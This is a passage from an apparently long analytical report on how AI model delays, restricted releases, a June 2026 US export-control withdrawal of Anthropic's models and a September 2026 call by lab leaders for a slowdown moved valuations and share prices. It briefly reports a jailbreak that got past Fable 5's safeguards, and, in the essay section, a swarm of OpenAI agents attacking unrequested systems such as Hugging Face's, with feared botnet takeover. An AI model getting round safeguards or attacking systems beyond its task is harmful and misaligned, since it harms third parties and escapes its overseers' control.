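| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | July 16, 2026 | June to an unannounced date | down 4.4% at the close |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | by early 2026 | end of 2025 to a later date | none, because xAI was private |

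The Behemoth figure comes from Quartz. For Avocado, TradingKey's *Meta Platforms Inc Stock (META) Moved Down by 3.29% on Mar 13* reports that Meta's sector fell 0.5% the same day. If Meta's shares normally move in line with the sector, their abnormal return was about −2.8%. TradingKey also mentions regulatory pressure on Meta, so the delay may not explain all of it.

Alphabet's shares fell the most of the three. They were down nearly 3% soon after the report and 4.44% by the close, according to *推迟发布旗舰AI模型，谷歌重挫4.44%* (Chen, 2026). Alphabet's delay was also probably the biggest surprise, because Pichai had publicly named a month. Meta had never committed to a date for Behemoth, and investors may already have had doubts about it.

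These falls reflect both lost time and news that the model was weak. A delay for a reason outside the company's control would help separate the two effects. OpenAI had one the same summer, when it held back GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, which was worried about misuse. If anything, such a request suggests that a model is strong. But OpenAI has no daily share price, so nobody can compare its investors' reaction with Alphabet's.

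The reactions would probably have been larger at a company that only developed AI. Meta and Alphabet earn most of their money from advertising, and Alphabet also has a large cloud business. If, for illustration, frontier models made up a fifth of Alphabet's value and the whole loss came from them, a 4.4% fall in the company's value would mean a 22% fall in that part. But a poor model could also hurt search and cloud sales.

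These cases probably overstate the typical reaction to a delay, because journalists are more likely to write about a delay when the share price moves. Meta also repeatedly postponed developers' access to its Muse Spark model in the spring of 2026 (Reuters, *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers*, 2026). Bao attributes the first postponement to bugs and missing infrastructure. There is no comparable report of Meta's shares falling on that news, though they did drop more than 5% in after-hours trading in April, when Meta raised its spending forecast.

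Spending worries and staff departures also make Alphabet's longer decline hard to interpret. Its shares fell about 9% between late April and July 21, lagging the other large technology companies, but were still up nearly 13% for the year (Sophia and Singh, *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*). They fell about 7% in a single day in June. InvestingCube's *Alphabet Stock Is Flashing Red* (2026) links that drop mainly to the loss of senior AI researchers to competitors, and partly to a court ruling. Investors may take departures as a sign of trouble too, since researchers know how good the unreleased models are.

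The delay was still a concern when Alphabet reported its results on July 22. Cloud revenue had grown 82%, compared with the 64% analysts expected, yet the shares fell more than 3% after hours. Sophia and Cai reported in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* that analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays used the earnings call to question Google's pace of model releases. Alphabet also raised its planned capital expenditure by $15 billion that day, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

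Apple's shares trailed the Nasdaq 100 by nine points in the first half of 2026, according to Stan's *Apple investors losing patience with AI delays after WWDC* (2026). Apple is not a frontier lab, but its case suggests that repeated delays can hurt a stock gradually over months, without a sharp fall on any one day.

Investors had no chance to react on the day of Musk's admission because xAI's owner, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was still private. SpaceX had bought xAI only weeks earlier, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, Electrek (2026) reported. When SpaceX leased computing capacity to Anthropic that spring, some observers thought Musk was giving up on frontier models. An investment analyst quoted in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) disagreed and said, "I wouldn't call it a stepping back".

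In July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, its first model since going public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November Musk told staff that the company was falling behind in AI, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). By then more than half of its revenue came from renting computing to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's payments alone were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. A lab that owns its data centers can therefore fall behind and still earn a good deal by renting them to the labs that overtook it, which should soften investors' reaction.

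In the statements Reuters quoted, neither Meta nor Google gave safety as the reason for its delay. Meta's spokesperson talked about the company's rapid progress, and Google's said the company was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". An outsider could easily have taken that to mean the government was holding up a powerful model. Meanwhile, employees were telling reporters that the model wasn't good enough at coding.

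### Models withheld as too dangerous

Labs have also held back models they described as too capable to release. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said people could misuse the full version, for example to produce misleading news articles. It first published a research paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

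The decision brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, and researchers complained that it was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI lost very little in sales, because it had no commercial language model at the time. The withholding was therefore a weak signal by Spence's test, since a lab with a much worse model could have done the same. The paper and the samples were better evidence, because readers could judge them directly.

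Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2. Nothing shows that this decision helped bring about the investment. OpenAI had also set up a new company that could take outside investment, and Microsoft became OpenAI's main cloud supplier under the deal.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it had many business customers who would have paid for the model. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. It gave access to a limited group of organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

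Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all Anthropic shareholders, were in that group. Their engineers could use the model, so these investors didn't have to guess whether it was strong. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) extends Spence's model to cases where some employers have direct but imperfect information about workers. Some able workers then skip the costly signal and take jobs with the best-informed employers. Likewise, a lab with a strong unreleased model can show it privately to a few investors and raise money from them, whatever everyone else thinks of its pause.

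Danger may not have been the only reason to limit access. A lab short of computing capacity might also limit access to a model that is expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of capacity that spring. It loosened customers' usage limits as soon as it announced its deal for SpaceX's computing capacity in May.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, with the restricted release of Mythos Preview in between. Revenue grew even faster, which can explain the increase without any reward for holding the model back. Investors paid about 27 times annualized revenue in February, based on the company's figure of $14 billion, and 20.5 times in May. Multiples normally fall as a company grows, though, and this one might have fallen further without Mythos Preview.

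Mythos Preview probably improved Anthropic's reputation for technical strength, and GPT-2 did the same for OpenAI on a smaller scale. But both labs showed people what their models could do. A lab that withheld a model and showed nothing would have much less reason to expect the same benefit. These cases are also weak evidence about a pause in training, when there may be no finished model to show. Anthropic's decision in late November to delay its next model is closer to a training pause.

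### Making a safety reason believable

Investors need to know whether the model is strong and whether the lab stopped because of danger. A convincing answer to one question may not settle the other. A mediocre model can deceive its users or break out of a test environment, so evidence of dangerous behavior doesn't prove that a lab is ahead. A lab with an excellent model may also hold it back for commercial reasons.

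Outside evaluators can help with both questions if they have access to the unreleased model. In the earlier example, a lab's pause cut investors' estimate to 767. Suppose an evaluator compares paused labs' models with those of their rivals, and gives a favorable report to 90% of the labs that are ahead and 20% of those that are behind. Of the 70 paused labs that are ahead, 63 get a favorable report, and so do 24 of the 120 that are behind. A favorable report therefore raises the chance that the lab is ahead to 72%, and the estimate to about 910. An unfavorable report cuts the estimate to about 647.

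Letting evaluators in passes Spence's test, unlike the pause, because it does a strong lab little harm but exposes a weak one. If access became routine, investors would start to suspect labs that refused it. Anthropic is reportedly willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which should help its credibility, provided the evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes. A lab that chooses its evaluator, limits the tests and approves the report could get a favorable result with a weak model.

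Published evidence is most useful when outsiders can check it, because a struggling lab can produce good scores that they can't verify. Meta had said Behemoth beat competing models on some benchmarks, but people inside the company told reporters that its real performance might not match those claims. Quartz also notes that Meta admitted tuning the version of a Llama model it entered on a popular chatbot leaderboard.

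A previously unknown flaw in widely used software is much harder to fake, because the people who maintain the software can confirm it. Publishing the details before the flaw is fixed would help attackers, but a lab can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its findings right away and the findings themselves after the fix. Anyone can then check that the findings match the fingerprint. Anthropic did this for some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

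Investors can also look at what a lab's staff do during a pause. Companies with weak models have generally tried to improve them. Google, for example, changed its training data, and xAI hired two executives from the coding startup Cursor. If a lab says it has stopped for safety, investors would expect it to move researchers and computing to safety work and publish the results. That would slow down a lab that urgently needs those researchers to catch up. Outsiders would find the change hard to verify, though, because a lab can rename a team without changing what the team does. An auditor with access to records of computing use could check more reliably.

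Leaks make it riskier for a lab to lie about the reason for a delay. The Bloomberg report on Gemini drew on ten current and former employees, and the New York Times had three sources for the Avocado delay. A lab that cited safety to hide a failed training run would have to expect some of its staff to contradict it, possibly within days. If the company is listed, shareholders could also sue over a false explanation. Investors therefore have more reason to believe a safety explanation once several months have passed without a leak contradicting it.

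Before it knows how a model will turn out, a lab can also publish which test result will make it pause. If it does, and an outside evaluator runs the test, managers have less room to use safety as an excuse for a bad model. The condition has to be specific, because a vague one lets the lab decide afterwards whether it applies.

Strong evidence of danger may also persuade governments to act, and a lab can't control how they respond. In June 2026, two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a US export control order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for every user.

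## June 2026: the US government withdraws one company's models

*The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner's analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the United States acquired a de facto licensing system for advanced AI models in 2026. The government calls the system a voluntary framework and has not published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the think tank Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only". In June the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next one.

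Anthropic had to stop selling its best models for 19 days while its rivals kept selling theirs. Because the government forced the pause, investors had little reason to suspect Anthropic of hiding a weak model, as they might after a voluntary pause. The case is therefore useful for judging how much a lab loses from missed sales and a weaker competitive position alone.

### The order and its reversal

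Anthropic had filed a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1. On June 9 it released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that safeguards prevent Fable 5's users from using the underlying model's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

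Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore access for certain trusted partners. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter against the jailbreak.

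### Sales and customers

Every other Anthropic model stayed on sale. Claude Code, the company's fast-growing programming tool, ran on the older Opus and Sonnet models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Opus cost $25 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), half the $50 charged for the withdrawn models.

Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, the company would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If the two withdrawn models would have brought in a tenth of that, their sales would have been about $240 million. Anthropic would have lost only half of this amount, roughly 1% of its second-quarter revenue, if every customer had gone back to Opus and used it just as much. The tenth is a guess, but Fable 5 had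 been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting court documents, had Canadian developers using Fable 5 to build its product. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that the company claimed in a federal complaint that losing access threatened its existence. A company in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to describe the harm in strong terms, and one customer is limited evidence.

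There appear to be no public figures on how many customers moved to a rival. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. But that move had begun months earlier, after a dispute over military use of Claude, so it shows little about the effect of the withdrawal. It does show how quickly a large customer can leave once it decides to.

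The Reuters account of Anthropic's later prospectus, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), gives no figure for sales lost in June. Anthropic warned of possible "material revenue losses" from the events of February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. As for the June order, it warned that the government could take similar action again, and that such measures could harm its reputation with customers and investors regardless of how they ended.

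The quarterly results are more informative. Nearly all of the 19-day withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, although Fable 5, the flagship model, was back on sale from the first day. Some customers may have left in June and stayed away, but competition from OpenAI, which Mowshowitz blames, probably explains most of the slowdown.

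### The search for a price

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, and it had just raised $65 billion, so no new funding round showed how investors valued it after the withdrawal. The closest thing to a live price was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that lets traders bet on Anthropic's value without owning shares. The contract fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on Saturday, June 13, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). It had traded above $1,800 after Fable 5's launch, so more than half of its fall from that peak apparently came before the order.

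A 3.7% fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is about $36 billion. Lost sales can't explain a fall that large, even allowing for traders' uncertainty about how long the ban would last. On June 18, FutureSearch thought the models would probably return in July but might stay off sale until the end of January 2027. If the models made up half of all sales and no customer switched to an older one, a ban until then would have cost about $15 billion in revenue at June's rate, and less in profit. The rest of the fall would have to come from a weaker competitive position or fear of further government action.

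However, the contract is a poor guide to what large investors thought. Traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, which is tiny next to the company's value. SpaceX also began trading on the day of the order, as Basu noted in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* (2026), and its debut was changing investors' views of what a large AI company might be worth.

Private trades in existing shares, however, implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI by July 10, as Dina reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's figure was 24% above the price of its May round, so the withdrawal had not put off every buyer. But few trades took place because almost nobody was selling, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) also reported that Anthropic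 had warned in May that any share sale without its board's approval was void, so some buyers may not own the shares they paid for.

Augment, a marketplace for private shares, estimated Anthropic's value at about $1.4 trillion in its second-quarter ranking. The $1.2 trillion figure is 14% lower, but it comes from a different platform, so the gap may reflect differences in method more than the ban. EconoTimes' "June" value of $998 billion is no better a measure of investors' reaction, because it uses the share price from the funding round.

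The listed companies Amazon and Alphabet owned large stakes in Anthropic. The order came after the stock market had closed for the weekend, so their shares could first react on Monday, June 15. There is no clear report of either share moving on the news that day. At midday a week later, Alphabet was down 6% and Amazon 4%, according to Moadel's *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety* (2026). Both Moadel and Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attribute those falls to worries about AI spending.

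Even a real reaction would have been hard to see in Amazon's share price. The shares Amazon could get by converting its notes were worth about $108 billion at the price of the funding round. A 3.7% fall in their value would have cost Amazon $4 billion, or about 0.2% of its total value of more than $2 trillion. Amazon later reported a gain of $53.4 billion for the quarter, mostly from Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*.

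Amazon may have prompted the ban. Roytburg describes media reports that its researchers found the jailbreak and took it to the White House, though some reports suggest that they went to Anthropic first. The researchers may have acted only out of alarm, but Amazon also sells competing models, and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought it would lose little if the leading lab had a setback. Rivals' share prices are no more useful than the backers', since OpenAI was private, xAI was part of newly listed SpaceX, and Google was both a competitor and a backer.

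### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to hold back too. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

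| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | export control order | request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Stage of release | Fable 5 already on general sale | before general sale |
| Access during the limits | nobody outside at first, then certain trusted partners | a small group of trusted partners |
| Length of the limits | 19 days | 13 days |

OpenAI probably lost less than Anthropic, because its customers had to wait for a new product while Anthropic's lost one they were already using. However, OpenAI has published no figure for the sales it missed.

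For a few days at the end of June, the government held back both companies' newest models. This resembled a very short joint pause on releases, except that it covered only American companies. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese labs develop and sell competing models abroad. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern in its prospectus. A pause by every American lab would protect them from losing customers to each other, but not to labs in other countries.

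Before the request to OpenAI, it was unclear whether the government was singling Anthropic out or starting a policy for the whole industry, as Lee noted in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Once investors knew that OpenAI faced limits too, they had less reason to expect Anthropic to lose ground to it.

### Publicity and political risk

A ban on national security grounds could also advertise a model by suggesting that it is unusually powerful. The effect was probably small in this case because Fable 5 had already been on sale and its test results were public. The government objected to a specific way around the safeguards, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code, Roytburg reported. Anthropic made the same argument by pointing to GPT-5.5, which may have been its best defense, but in doing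 so it also told customers where else they could get the capability.

The political damage is harder to dismiss. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military use of its models, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that hostility to the company mattered more than fear of the model. According to FutureSearch, David Sacks blamed Anthropic, saying it had refused to fix the jailbreak. If so, the company had some choice in what happened. The process gave investors little reassurance, because a Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

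FutureSearch compared its forecasts from before and after the order, then repeated some of the forecasts when the government lifted the order. "Pessimistic" here means that FutureSearch gave a worse result a 10% chance.

| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the ban | June 18 | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | not updated |
| Value 90 days after listing, central | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
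| Value 90 days after listing, pessimistic | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |
| Listing date, pessimistic | May 2027 | April 2028 | during 2027 |

The ban did not change the revenue forecast, and FutureSearch raised its central valuation because of SpaceX's debut. Almost all of the damage was in the pessimistic cases, partly because Anthropic would have to disclose the ban to regulators and investors before listing, which could delay the share sale. The pessimistic valuation recovered about three-quarters of its fall once the ban ended. The remaining $30 billion is a rough estimate of what the precedent cost in a bad outcome, but it is one forecaster's judgment, and no investor paid a price based on it.

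If FutureSearch is roughly right, the withdrawal worried investors mainly because the government could do it again. A lab that chose to pause wouldn't create that fear, so even the small market reaction to the withdrawal may overstate the cost of a voluntary pause of the same length.

### Stopping sales and stopping training

However, the ban is a poor guide to the cost of a long training pause, because Anthropic could keep training its next model while Fable 5 was off sale. It could also use some of the computing capacity that had served Fable 5's customers. The restriction on foreign employees might have slowed its research, but it is unclear by how much.

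A finished model also keeps its abilities while it is off the market. It loses value as rivals release better models, but much less over 19 days than over six months. A training pause hurts sales later but doesn't break what customers have already built. Legion's developers could have kept working through a training pause at Anthropic, at least until a competitor using a newer model overtook them.

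## September 2026: rival chief executives call for a joint slowdown

The June order stopped one company's sales, but in September the heads of four competing labs called for the whole industry to slow down. All four did so on a Saturday, so investors had time to think before American markets opened on Monday. No lab had changed its plans by then, so Monday's prices show how investors reacted to a higher chance of an industry-wide slowdown. They might react quite differently to an actual one.

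### Nine hours on September 12

At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the responses. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

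Only Altman added a specific promise. His post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators the same access that Anthropic had just offered them. He then narrowed the rest of his message by writing that pacing did not mean "stopping", according to *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

In an interview released the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so investors had two pieces of news to react to on Monday.

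Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so it had the most obvious financial reason to object.

### What the essay asks for

Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

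The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
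3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Evaluators don't slow a lab down much, so this step costs far less than a pause, but it may still help investors judge a lab's claims. According to Parekh, the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can redact passages only for reasons such as security, legal constraints and commercial confidentiality, and the evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered.

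Amodei makes no comparable promise about the pace of research. The essay defines pacing as something other than a halt to training, and its second step would depend on rules that cover every American frontier lab. Parekh says this is because nobody should fall behind competitors for slowing down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

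Anthropic had already explained why it thought a pause by one lab would achieve little: "It would change who the front-runner is." *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this statement second-hand. In the pricing formula, losing the lead reduces s, the lab's share of future profits.

Amodei also argues that American labs could slow by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. To protect that lead, the plan would deny China advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

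### Sincerity and self-interest

Anthropic was in a good position to ask everyone to slow down. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Thompson allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the call might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also help the leading labs strategically. The investor Gavin Baker said the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long run, according to Olson in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026).

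A bigger complaint is that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Olson reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both repeatedly warned of this.

The pricing formula shows how much such a freeze could be worth. The lab in the earlier example is worth $900 billion if investors expect it to win 35% of future profits. Suppose they come to expect open competition to cut that to 32%. The lab is then worth 300 + 640 − 100 = 840. A six-month joint pause that somehow kept its share at 35% would make it worth 879, even after the delay. A leader that expects its rivals to catch up can therefore gain from a joint slowdown without caring about safety at all. (The gain disappears if the rivals simply catch up six months later.)

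Late on Saturday night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that protect the companies it regulates.

Investors learn little about a lab's motives if it refuses the challenge to slow down alone. A lab that only wanted to protect its lead would refuse, but so would a sincere lab that believed a lone slowdown would just hand the lead to someone less careful. Investors would learn more if a lab accepted, since slowing alone is expensive. The labs could also have accepted the challenge together, although an agreement between rivals without government approval might have broken competition law.

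### Monday's trading

On Monday, September 14, chip shares fell sharply, while shares in three of the largest chip buyers rose. The morning figures for Micron, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 are from about 10:06 a.m. and come from 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026). The other morning figures come from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, published at 11:26 a.m. Most closing figures come from 정 (2026), *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, with Micron's from 刘 (2026), *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, and the sector's from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

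| Share or index | Monday morning | Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | down more than 3% | −3.36% |
| Micron | down more than 7% | −5.25% |
| AMD | down 5% to 6% | −4.40% |
| Intel | down 5% to 6% | −5.59% |
| Marvell | down 5% to 6% | −7.32% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | down almost 6% | −5.86% |
| Alphabet | up almost 2% | |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% | |
| Meta | up about 1.4% | |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% | |
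| Communication services (S&P 500 sector) | | +2.79% |
| Nasdaq composite | down 0.81% | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | down about 0.5% | −0.48% |

Reports of the market close focused on the chipmakers, but the communication services sector, which Alphabet and Meta dominate, rose 2.79%. That was more than either company had gained in the morning, so at least one of them, and probably both, must have risen further by the close. No similar evidence is available for Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to other sectors.

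The losses spread beyond chips. Corning, which makes optical fiber, was down more than 9% in the morning, and Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts for data centers, were down more than 8%. Roytburg also reports pressure on neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out computing for AI. In Europe, ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that South Korea's Kospi index lost 3.3%, pulled down by Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix.

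A rough calculation of abnormal returns is possible from the closing figures. It leaves out α, which is tiny over a single day, and uses two values of β because the true values are uncertain:

| | Actual return | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| Micron | −5.3% | −4.8% | −4.3% |
| AMD | −4.4% | −3.9% | −3.4% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | −5.4% | −4.9% |
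| Communication services | +2.8% | +3.3% | +3.8% |

The choice of β hardly matters here because the whole market barely moved. Using an index that contains AI companies understates the effect, but Choe notes that more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell. If the rest of the market was roughly flat, abnormal returns were close to actual returns.

Nvidia's shares often move by 3% in a day, so its fall alone would be weak evidence. A drop of nearly 6% in an index of chip companies is much less common. The returns of that index and the communication services sector differed by more than eight percentage points.

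### Why the biggest spenders gained

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg in terms of capital expenditure. If AI keeps improving rapidly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn returns on what they already own. Revenue could keep rising while spending fell, leaving the companies with much more cash. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it was still using the ones it had.

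Suppose a cloud company generates $160 billion of cash a year from its business and spends $150 billion on chips and data centers, leaving $10 billion. If a slowdown lets it cut that spending to $90 billion, and slower growth costs it $10 billion of cash, it has $60 billion left, while its suppliers lose $60 billion in sales.

Canceling data centers saves cash this year, but it leaves shareholders worse off if those data centers would have earned more than they cost. Luria's explanation therefore works best if investors already doubted that the latest spending would pay off. Investors showed signs of such doubt earlier in the year, when worries about AI spending weighed on shares of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon.

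The cloud companies may also have had a coordination problem. Each one risks losing customers if it stops building while the others continue, so each may build more than it would like. A slowdown by all the labs would give every cloud company a reason to cut back at the same time. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors whom 刘 quotes, argued more cautiously that slower growth in AI spending might hurt profits, but better cash flow would give share prices some support.

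The earlier comparison of portfolios made Google, Amazon and Microsoft look like some of the biggest losers in a joint pause because it counted all of the suppliers' lost sales as lost profit. But cloud companies buy the computing equipment they rent out, so when demand weakens, they can pass part of the loss to chipmakers by ordering less. Their long contracts with Anthropic also make their income more secure than a chipmaker's next order, but limit how much they can save, because they must still build the capacity they have promised.

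Amazon doesn't fit Luria's explanation well. It spends heavily on data centers and should have gained from cutting back, yet its shares fell. Investors may have worried about its stake in Anthropic, though Alphabet also has a large stake and its shares rose. Rising oil prices that day may also have hurt Amazon because it runs a huge delivery business.

SpaceX's shares fell 2%, according to Choe, after Musk backed the slowdown. SpaceX has its own AI lab, but it was also renting computing capacity to Anthropic, so a slowdown could reduce its income as a supplier. The fall therefore doesn't show how investors thought a slowdown would affect an AI lab.

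### Competitors that would keep going

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, disagreed that a slowdown would reduce spending. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, software companies, Meta and other model developers could use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down at all.

If Ives is right, the laggards should keep buying chips, and Nvidia should lose little. Investors in chip companies didn't share that confidence on Monday. Meta's rise fits both explanations, because the company spends heavily on data centers and its models were behind. Alphabet's rise fits Luria's explanation better, because Hassabis had just endorsed the slowdown and Google would presumably slow down too. But Google had struggled that summer to finish a competitive model, so it might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone.

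The price of a joint pause depends heavily on whether labs outside the agreement catch up. In the pricing example, a lab that joins an industry-wide pause keeps its 35% share only if no outside lab gains on it. If outside labs took two percentage points from it, its loss would nearly triple, from $21 billion for the delay alone to about $59 billion. A slowdown by four American labs would then start to resemble a unilateral pause by a group.

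China's Z.AI, which had not joined the call for a slowdown, raised another $5 billion that weekend by selling shares and convertible bonds, according to a Reuters report that Roytburg cites. A sale of that size normally takes longer than a weekend to arrange, so Z.AI's investors were almost certainly not reacting to Amodei's essay. But the sale shows that a Chinese lab could raise money to expand while its American competitors were discussing restraint.

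China's computing capacity may limit how quickly its labs could take advantage of a slowdown. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. On that view, American labs could slow down without losing their lead, at least while export controls keep working. Tighter controls would protect the labs, but Nvidia and ASML would lose Chinese customers. That part of Amodei's plan could explain some of Monday's fall in the two companies' shares, although he had argued for such controls for years, so investors had little reason to be surprised.

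### Other reasons for Monday's prices

Investors had other bad news on September 14. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5% for the first time since October 2023, then ended the day just below it. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, and Brent crude settled at $105.68 a barrel. 정 reports that traders saw about a 92% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week.

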